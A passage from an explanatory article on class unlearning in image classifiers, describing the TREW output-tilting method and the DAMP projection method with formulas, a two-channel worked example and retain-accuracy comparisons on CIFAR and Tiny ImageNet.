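where p is the original model's probability, r_y is the similarity of class y to the forget class, and β sets the strength of the tilt. Suppose the original model gives an image 90% automobile, 6% truck and 4% ship. With β = 0, the target is 60% truck and 40% ship, which is exactly what a logit mask would output. If the similarities are 0.9 for trucks and 0.2 for ships, a β of 3 raises the target for trucks to about 92%.

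TREW raised the share accepted as trucks to 83.6%, much closer to the retrained model's share. It also came close to retraining on MNIST, with 71.3% against the retrained model's 74.6% when the digit 8 should look like a 3, and on CIFAR-100, with 71.4% against 74.9% when a beaver should look like a shrew. But TREW targets only the outputs. A model could match a retrained one on this test and still represent the class in its features, so the test cannot replace relearning, only complement it.

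### Removing directions instead of channels

If the class survives as a pattern across many channels, deleting whole channels is a blunt way to remove it. The method of Hatami and colleagues, Depth-Aware Modulation by Projection (DAMP), works on the pattern itself. At each of five stages in the network, it averages the features of every class. It then finds the part of the forget class's average, μ_f, that no combination of the retained averages can reproduce:

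$$d = \mu_f - R R^{+}\mu_f, \qquad q = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

The columns of R are the retained averages, and RR⁺μ_f is the combination of them closest to μ_f. The unit vector q is the direction specific to the forget class. DAMP makes the next layer's weights W less sensitive to it:

$$W' = W\,(I - s\,q q^{\top})$$

Here s is the depth-dependent strength described earlier. At s = 1, the next layer ignores the direction completely.

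Suppose two channels have average activations of (1, 1) on a retained class and (3, 1) on the forget class. The closest multiple of the retained average is (2, 2), which leaves d = (1, −1). With s = 1, the next layer responds to the forget average as if it were (2, 2), which is twice the retained average, and its input for the retained class stays at (1, 1). Pruning the first channel would also remove the difference between the classes, but it would change the retained input to (0, 1).

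DAMP needs no gradients or fine-tuning. For single classes in ResNet-18, forget accuracy was 0% with every method below, and retain accuracy was:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 85.96% | 59.05% | 53.12% |
| DAMP | 86.20% | 59.34% | 52.80% |
| Logit masking | 86.82% | 59.76% | 53.49% |
| SSD | 65.11% | 31.90% | 25.51% |

SSD's figures are poor here but near-perfect in Muizz and colleagues' study, and its sensitivity to settings is a likely reason for the difference. Accuracy again can't distinguish DAMP from a mask, so the case for DAMP depends on the features. Hatami and colleagues compared the distances between classes in a five-layer network's features with those in a retrained network. When the forgotten class was frogs, DAMP's distances were closer to the retrained network's than those of the other methods, including masking and SSD.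 This is more direct evidence of removal than Xu and colleagues offer. Comparing how easily DAMP's network and a retrained one relearn the class would be a harder test, because DAMP removes the next layer's response to a direction, and fine-tuning could restore it.

The method also has difficulty when a network has many classes for its size. Removing ten of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes at once from the five-layer network lowered retain accuracy to 34.68%, compared with 54.69% after retraining. In the last layer of a ResNet20, which has 64 channels, the averages of 99 retained classes would normally span all 64 dimensions. They could then reproduce any forget average exactly, so d would be zero and the method would have nothing to remove. The balance rule also runs out of channels in this setting.

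DAMP also represents each class by a single average, which Hatami and colleagues acknowledge may not suit classes with several distinct forms. For example, CIFAR-20's household electrical devices class includes lamps and telephones, and the direction of its average may miss much of what distinguishes either one.
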